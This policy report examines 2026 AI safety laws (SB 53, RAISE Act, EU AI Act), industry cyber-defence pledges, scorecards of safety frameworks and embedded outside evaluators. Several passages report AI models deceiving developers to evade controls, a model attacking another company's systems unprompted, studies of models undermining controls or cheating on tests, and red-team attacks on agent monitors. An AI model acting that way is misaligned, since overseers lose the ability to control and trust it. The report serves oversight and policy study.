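
### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories are a far broader group than the Forum. TechInformed later counted more than 150 of them, including Google, Hugging Face, major banks and security companies such as CrowdStrike.

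OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks frontier developers to provide responsible access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help, especially for critical infrastructure defenders with small budgets. The signatories also want developers to make AI agents traceable, invest in authorised testing and share threat assessments, and they want governments to expand trusted access programmes faster.

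The letter does not specify an amount for the funding, a number of defenders to reach or a deadline. It also sets no minimum standard for refusals or classifiers, and no level of danger at which a developer should hold back a model. The signatories ask security companies and technology partners, but not developers, for measured progress on things such as how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks. An organisation joins by submitting its name for approval. Its signature is good evidence that it takes the threat seriously, but not that it has adopted any of the practices in the table.

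OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "consensus safeguards" now and stronger rules as models improve. It also says governments should require developers and the companies that host their models to secure the systems they control.

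## What does the law require developers to publish, and what may they withhold?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A similar New York law takes effect a year later. The European Union regulates the same kind of model through its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

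| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | EU: AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
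| Public documents | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| For the regulator only | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Full model report before release, and incident reports |
| Cyber attacks covered | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Same | Large-scale attacks that a model enables, including misuse by people |
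| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is breaking one's own framework an offence? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Not in itself |

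### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

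The law doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. A company could describe weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it put them in place. Because it is an offence for a company to break its own framework, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The next table compares the required contents with the disclosure checklist.

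| Checklist item | What SB 53 makes a large developer publish |
|---|---|
| Threshold finding | A summary of the risk assessments and their results |
| Safeguard layers | The general approach, and steps taken under the framework for this model |
| Measured performance | No specific figures |
| Wrongly blocked users | Nothing |
| Outside testers | How far they were involved |
| Access terms | General restrictions and conditions on use |
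| Remaining weaknesses | Nothing specific |
| Misuse found after release | Nothing. The most severe incidents go to the state in confidence. |

OpenAI's card for Astra and Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 contain much more than the legal minimum. If a developer published only that minimum, outsiders could not judge its safeguards.

The law is weaker still on cyber misuse because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model can meet it by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model itself acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

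Three hypothetical attacks, each causing $2 billion in damage, show where the line falls:

- A criminal has a model write the exploits but directs every stage of the attack. This is probably outside the definition, because a person supervised the model.
- A criminal gives a model a goal and leaves it to run the whole attack. This is probably inside, although the law doesn't define "meaningful".
- A model attacks another company's systems during a test, without anyone having asked it to. This is inside.

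The law therefore covers unauthorised model actions better than it covers misuse. The legislature's findings mention malicious use and AI-enabled hacking, and the law calls for liberal interpretation, so the state could argue for a broader reading. Read literally, though, the law lets a developer say little about how it stops human attackers.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang stole the weights of a model like Astra but hadn't yet used them, this clause wouldn't require a report.

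A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

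For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation equals 0.01% of revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. The state may also struggle to discover a breach, since most of the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations to the authorities.

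### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

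The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap on cyber misuse. Unlike California's law, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and it starts the 72-hour period for reporting an incident as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company therefore can't wait for the end of a long investigation to report.

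New York's act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. Large developers must pay the office's costs and file a statement with it every two years that includes details of their owners. The office can write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information, so it could require figures on safeguards without a new law. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power over what developers publish.

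### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a threshold one-tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025), so the European rules reach more models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of these models: testing them, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

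The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but regulators will presume that a developer following the Code complies, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art". The two American laws don't set a standard for the quality of measures.

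The Code also covers cyber misuse directly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, follows the Code in defining cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model can pose this risk by making attacks much easier for criminals or much more damaging. The definition applies whether or not a person steers the model.

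Developers who sign the Code must send the EU's AI Office a full report on a model before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The public may see only a summary. European officials should therefore know more about a developer's cyber safeguards than Californian officials do, even if the public doesn't.

The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some leeway.

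A developer that breaks its own framework doesn't commit a separate offence under the Code, but would find it harder to argue that it had met its duties under the AI Act. The European Commission could then demand information or access to the model, or order a recall. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

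These rules may become lighter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Brussels has "just agreed to thin out" an approach close to the one OpenAI wants for the United States.

### How the laws changed OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. The table compares the Frontier Governance Framework's cyber tiers with the Preparedness Framework's levels.

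| Legal tier | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | None | Includes models that give material help to attacks by known methods |
| Tier 2 | High | Names "small organizations" as the attackers who gain substantial uplift |
| Tier 3 | Critical | Almost none in the definition, but adds examples such as adapting to a target's defences |

OpenAI's legal document uses the broader European concept of cyber risk and includes attacks by "malicious actors" whom a model helps, which SB 53 doesn't clearly require. California's attorney general might therefore be able to enforce promises about misuse that the state's own definition leaves out. OpenAI could reply that an SB 53 framework concerns only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and that the rest of the document exists for the EU.

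The legal document applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. It also omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model, which is in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was following that voluntary policy when it paused work on Astra in August. If it broke the promise in future, the state would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework counted as part of the legal framework, or that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

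Anthropic keeps its voluntary and legal documents separate. Separating them lets a company make ambitious promises without risking a fine for each one, but a reader who sees a firm promise has to check which document contains it.

The laws tightened some procedures. OpenAI's leaders can change the Preparedness Framework themselves, but material changes to the legal document go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI must publish those changes with its reasons within 30 days. It also promises to decide every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, with some exceptions.

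METR's sample framework, following the Code, includes at least one tier above what the developer's models can already do, so that the company has a plan before it needs one. But Astra met OpenAI's definition of Tier 3, the highest tier in the May version, so that version does not describe a more dangerous cyber model or what OpenAI would do about one.

METR also shows that a tier can be defined more precisely. One version of its sample sets a cyber tier at the point where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could still dispute the choice of challenges, but an outsider could repeat the test.

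### What developers may leave out

California and New York let a developer redact published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The developer first judges which redactions are "necessary", and neither law requires an official to approve that judgement. A company can also avoid the redaction rules by writing less, because the laws require summaries of risk assessments and a two-sentence summary may contain nothing to redact.

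Both states also exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws, so the public cannot obtain them through records requests. From 2027, California must publish anonymised annual totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. If few incidents meet the narrow definition, these totals may reveal little about everyday misuse.

Company policies allow redactions too. Anthropic expects its public risk reports to leave out details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. Those details are less relevant to cyber safeguards than, for example, the number of serious jailbreaks a company has found.

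### The case for and against secrecy

Publishing some details would help attackers. If a developer disclosed that its monitoring system flags any account that sends five suspicious requests within an hour, an attacker would send only four to avoid being flagged. Publishing the test prompts would let an attacker practise on them, and publishing a working jailbreak before fixing it would be worse.

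If a developer discloses its classifier's error rate, such as 5% of harmful requests missed, attackers don't learn which requests get through or how to write them. A determined attacker could estimate the rate anyway by sending requests, at the risk of losing some accounts. Customers and regulators gain much more from the figure because they can't run such experiments on a large scale.

Totals could help criminals in one way, by showing which company has the weakest protection. But the same figures would put pressure on that company to improve, and attackers already share tips about which models are easy to fool. In July, FAR.AI also published the cost of breaking several leading models' safeguards, so criminals would have such comparisons even if developers kept their totals secret.

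Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding training methods or customer names, but a weaker one for withholding how a safeguard works, because the public benefits when competitors copy a good safeguard. Developers may invest less in safeguards if they have to disclose every detail, but this concern hardly applies to figures on how well the safeguards perform.

Secrecy is harmful mainly because it weakens competition on safeguards. Customers who can't tell strong safeguards from weak ones have no reason to prefer the company with better protection, so its competitors have less reason to catch up. Independent testers can sometimes reveal the difference, but usually only after the model is on sale.

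The case for secrecy is much stronger for discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. Attackers could use the finding itself, and replacing a flawed method in millions of devices can take years. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses that their models had found and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said they had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

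Even so, restricting the findings protects only temporarily, since another laboratory may find the same weakness with its own model. It also doesn't justify withholding information about the new safeguards. The companies could publish how often their models refuse requests for cryptographic attacks without revealing any of the mathematics.

### Ways to disclose more safely

A developer can give outside reviewers the full report and publish a summary. The reviewers can then say whether the summary is fair and whether the redactions hide anything that would change its conclusion. This works only if the reviewers can see the underlying evidence and publish an unfavourable opinion. Anthropic's policy provides for such reviews in some cases, and the EU's system gives a similar role to the AI Office.

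A developer can also delay publishing details instead of withholding them forever. It could immediately announce that testers had found four serious jailbreaks, then describe the methods after fixing them. Software companies have long handled security flaws this way. This works better for a jailbreak with a quick fix than for one that exploits a basic weakness of language models.

Aggregate figures are the easiest to publish. For each model, a developer could give its refusal rate, the number of test prompts, the share of ordinary users it interrupts in a week and the number of accounts it has banned for cyber misuse. It could reserve the prompts, the monitoring rules and the attackers' methods for reviewers. None of the American laws requires developers to publish these figures, but the laws' redaction rules would not prevent it.

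### Federal proposals in the United States

Senate negotiators were working on a broader law in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

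The negotiators hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. It was also unclear how far the bill would cover cyber attacks. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three leading the talks, said they were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would assess whether very large developers' frameworks and internal governance were adequate. This would address a basic weakness of the state laws, which let a company comply by faithfully following a poor framework. How well the assessments worked would depend heavily on who licensed the assessors and who paid them.

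Developers themselves have asked for federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, argues that threats to national security, including cyber offence, make a federal framework necessary. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with common tests and independent assessment. It added that developers should put safety first if they can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities.

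OpenAI's blueprint of 21 October focuses on cyber defence. OpenAI wants governments to harmonise transparency and accountability rules and strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release. It also wants security duties to cover developers, hosts, the businesses that build products on models, and the people who use them. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. OpenAI says the plan is urgent because defenders have limited time before advanced attack abilities become widely available.

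Spreading the duties more widely makes sense, since a developer can't install patches for a hospital or fix a customer's weak passwords. But if the developer, the host and the customer all had to secure their own systems, each could blame the others after an attack, unless the law also said who had to keep records and who had to report it.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. It prefers national regulation that countries try to harmonise, with standards bodies and auditors taking on this role until such regulation exists.

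A federal law's effect on disclosure would depend on which state rules it replaced. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress gave the government power to block dangerous models but did not require developers to publish frameworks and test results, officials could learn more about cyber safeguards while the public learned less. Congress could avoid this by keeping the states' publication rules as a minimum.

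## How do outside observers check the commitments?

Outsiders can grade a company's promises by reading its safety framework, but they need access to its models, records or staff to find out whether it keeps them. Framework reviews provide the broadest published comparisons. People with inside access see better evidence, but usually at one company at a time and on terms the company helped set.

### Grading the documents

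Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped them into four dimensions that count equally:

- risk identification, which means finding dangers and working out how they could lead to harm
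- risk analysis and evaluation, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable and what measurements would reveal it
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the practice, 25% if it partly addressed it, and 100% only if it was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

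Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the team deliberately measured a young industry against much older ones. A more attainable target for a company is to match the best practice adopted by any of the twelve on each criterion. The resulting score would be 54% according to the study's results, three times the median, but 51% according to its abstract.

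The scores for safeguards against misuse are the most relevant to cyber attacks. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards would be good enough. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of their safeguards, and both left it to their own discretion. Without a measurable target, even an observer with all of a company's test results would struggle to tell whether it had kept its commitment.

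Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to commitments that Anthropic has since rewritten. Version 3.0 came out after their assessment closed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also replaced the versions the team graded. Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI still had the same framework in early December 2026.

### Grading by a panel

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than frameworks. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. They sent out a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then each gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

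Safety frameworks are one of the six domains. The institute took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI, so the panel considered the same four dimensions as Stelling and colleagues but gave its own grades.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
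| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
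| Z.ai | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+. The institute gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for their safety frameworks, though neither company has published one. They raised the grades slightly because both companies have dedicated safety teams, so the framework grade is partly a judgement of the company and not only of a document.

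### Why the scores differ

The choice of weights can change which company ranks first, even if the frameworks stay the same. If Stelling and colleagues had left out governance, OpenAI would have averaged 33%, ahead of Anthropic at 29%, and G42 would have dropped from third place to fifth. If they had counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would have overtaken Meta.

The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights, so a reviewer who considers thresholds more important than audits can grade accordingly. This makes good use of the panel's expertise, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out why a company got a B- instead of a C+. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, and anyone who disagrees with their weights can recalculate the totals.

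A company's score depends as much on which evidence assessors use as on how they weight it. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a promise in another document earned no credit. They gave OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up because its framework doesn't promise protection from retaliation, yet OpenAI is one of only two companies in the institute's index that have published a whistleblowing policy.

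Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about how attacks might unfold. Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Graders can also have ties to the companies they grade. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking. This makes G42's place weaker evidence of quality, but it doesn't prove bias, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will meet more of SaferAI's criteria.

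### How a good document can sit beside poor practice

A company can write an excellent framework and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also protect its models well and write little about it.

A company that keeps all its commitments may still have chosen poor ones. Under the criteria, a company gets credit for having a process, whatever its quality. A developer could set its cyber threshold so high that no dangerous model would cross it, and still get credit for having a threshold. It could also get credit for promising outside red-teaming before each release, even if it gave the testers only two days.

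The Future of Life Institute examines some of what companies do, such as the tests they have run, but it mostly has to take published accounts as true. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

Grades are still useful for finding commitments that are missing or too vague to check. They also show what is practical, because a company can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it. But a high grade is weak evidence that a model's cyber safeguards work.

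### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts by the models themselves.

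METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a critical reader with access can challenge a developer's conclusions. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to change the public report roughly as they had discussed.

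METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reaching that view required evidence about particular models, which grading the framework could not provide.

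These reviews cover automated research, sabotage and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), but not cyber misuse. The same method would suit cyber safeguards. A reviewer would need the unredacted jailbreak results, the records of banned accounts and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools.

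Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

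OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors who will look at model alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The work includes checking whether training rewards such behaviour and whether OpenAI could spot it in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.

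Both projects concern what models do on their own initiative. They could reveal a lot about the risk of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they aren't designed to measure how well OpenAI stops human attackers.

The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies separately agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

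The main argument for embedding outsiders is that dangers can appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad internal use. An outsider who reports that late can still advise on the release, but not on the risks the company has already taken.

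Short visits can be productive too. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Outsiders would probably not have found them by reading the companies' descriptions of their monitoring.

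Each outside team with access to a model gives thieves another possible way to reach it. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft gives the developer of a model like Astra good reason to make evaluators work on the developer's own secure computers, but it is a weaker reason to limit which questions they may ask.

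### Who pays, and who can hold back the findings

An evaluator who depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticise that developer. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. The Future of Life Institute considers some outside tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to have limited independence because the companies offered to pay for them.

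Unpaid evaluators still need the developer's permission to see anything, and a company can invite a more lenient reviewer next time. METR also helps companies develop the kind of framework it later reviews. This work gives METR useful knowledge, but may also make it harder for METR to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate.

Control over publication can matter more than money. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression. The contracts for actual evaluations vary widely.

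The terms of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic didn't do so. According to METR (2026), Anthropic could review and edit the Mythos 5.1 summary before it came out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a larger exercise, in which each participating company approved what METR could disclose about that company.

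The outside review with the deepest access also had the most redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

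| Evaluation | What the outsiders could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 (METR) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
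| Several developers, February to March 2026 (METR) | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and private information about monitoring | Each company approved the disclosure of its private information |
| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 (METR) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could say so |
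| Four months at OpenAI from November 2026 (Apollo Research) | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, and Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |

A veto is worse than a redaction because it can hide that a review ever took place. If outsiders write ten reviews and a company blocks the three most critical, the public sees only the seven more favourable ones and has no reason to suspect that any are missing. The METR team with employee-like access doesn't face this problem, because Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

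Common rules would make these arrangements easier to compare. METR (2025) mentions one attempt, a standard called AEF-1 that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If developers stated whether each evaluation meets the standard, readers wouldn't have to piece the terms together from separate announcements.

### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models for their governments. Their testers don't depend on developers for their salaries, and they may know things about real attackers that they can't share with a company.

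A government test result, such as GPT-5.5's success in the British institute's simulated network, can confirm or challenge a company's finding about whether a model reaches a capability threshold. If a developer had rated a model below its High level and a government team then saw it take over a realistic network without help, the developer would have to explain the difference. But a capability test provides little evidence about safeguards. To check those, testers would have to attack the finished product with its classifiers and account monitoring switched on.

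Companies can supplement private testing by hiring specialists in attacks. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside evaluations of offensive cybersecurity, among other risks. A government institute can report poor results more freely than a contractor because it doesn't risk losing a contract.

Government testing also has weaknesses. In the United States it is voluntary, so developers decide when to provide a model and how much access to give. The White House also kept its framework for these tests private. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had already criticised the system in April 2026, when the American centre was reportedly about to get a new director.

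Even when results must stay secret, a government could publish basic facts, such as which model it tested, for how long, and whether it attacked the safeguards or only measured the model's capabilities. Readers could then tell a thorough test from a cursory one.

### Attacks on the finished product

Independent testers can attack a company's public safeguards without inside access. For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The estimated cost was low for two of them.

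Cost is a more useful measure than a refusal rate because it reflects the whole system and how hard an attacker has to work. It also lets readers compare companies on the same scale. However, the results soon go out of date. FAR.AI published its ranking in July 2026, before OpenAI released Astra, and a developer can fix a known weakness within days.

The four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards without serious success were invited by its developer. Invited testers see more of the system, so their attacks are better informed and can be more thorough. FAR.AI's results are more independent because it chose its own methods and published its own ranking.

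Outside tests suggest that the best safeguards can withstand skilled people for a limited time, and that some large developers still have much weaker safeguards. The tests can't show how many real attackers have succeeded. Only the developers have the usage records that might show this.

### Watchdogs, journalists and whistleblowers

Watchdog groups compare what companies publish with what they said they would publish. This takes more patience than access, and it suits commitments with a set date. It also depends on a few people. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI Lab Watch and a related site about companies' safety claims were both last updated in September 2025, before Astra, Mythos or any of Anthropic's 2026 rewrites.

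Journalists can find out what companies never meant to publish. For example, press reports revealed that OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. The institute relied on investigative reporting for some of its evidence. But reporters often can't name their sources or show the documents, and a company can deny the story, as OpenAI did when the Financial Times reported the end of its preparedness team.

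Employees are best placed to know whether a company skipped a test or overruled its safety staff, but they also risk the most by saying so. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised them protection from retaliation. Complaints about that officer could go to the board instead. G42 also promised anonymous reporting, and Stelling and colleagues gave both companies 90% for it.

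In the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on investigating complaints and checking that the whistleblowing system works. An employee may therefore have a safe way to report a problem but no assurance that anyone will investigate it properly.

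The reviewers also found that companies' conduct didn't always match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. Such cases may discourage other employees from complaining publicly, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a company has kept its commitments.

### Scoring companies against earlier pledges

Every signatory to the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, so observers can simply check whether each has done so. Of the twenty signatories, four of which joined later, twelve (60%) had published one by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues list 01.AI and MiniMax, along with some of the original signatories, among those that had not.

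The signatories promised to publish frameworks and to set risk thresholds. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, so by that measure only 45% of the signatories had done both. These figures don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

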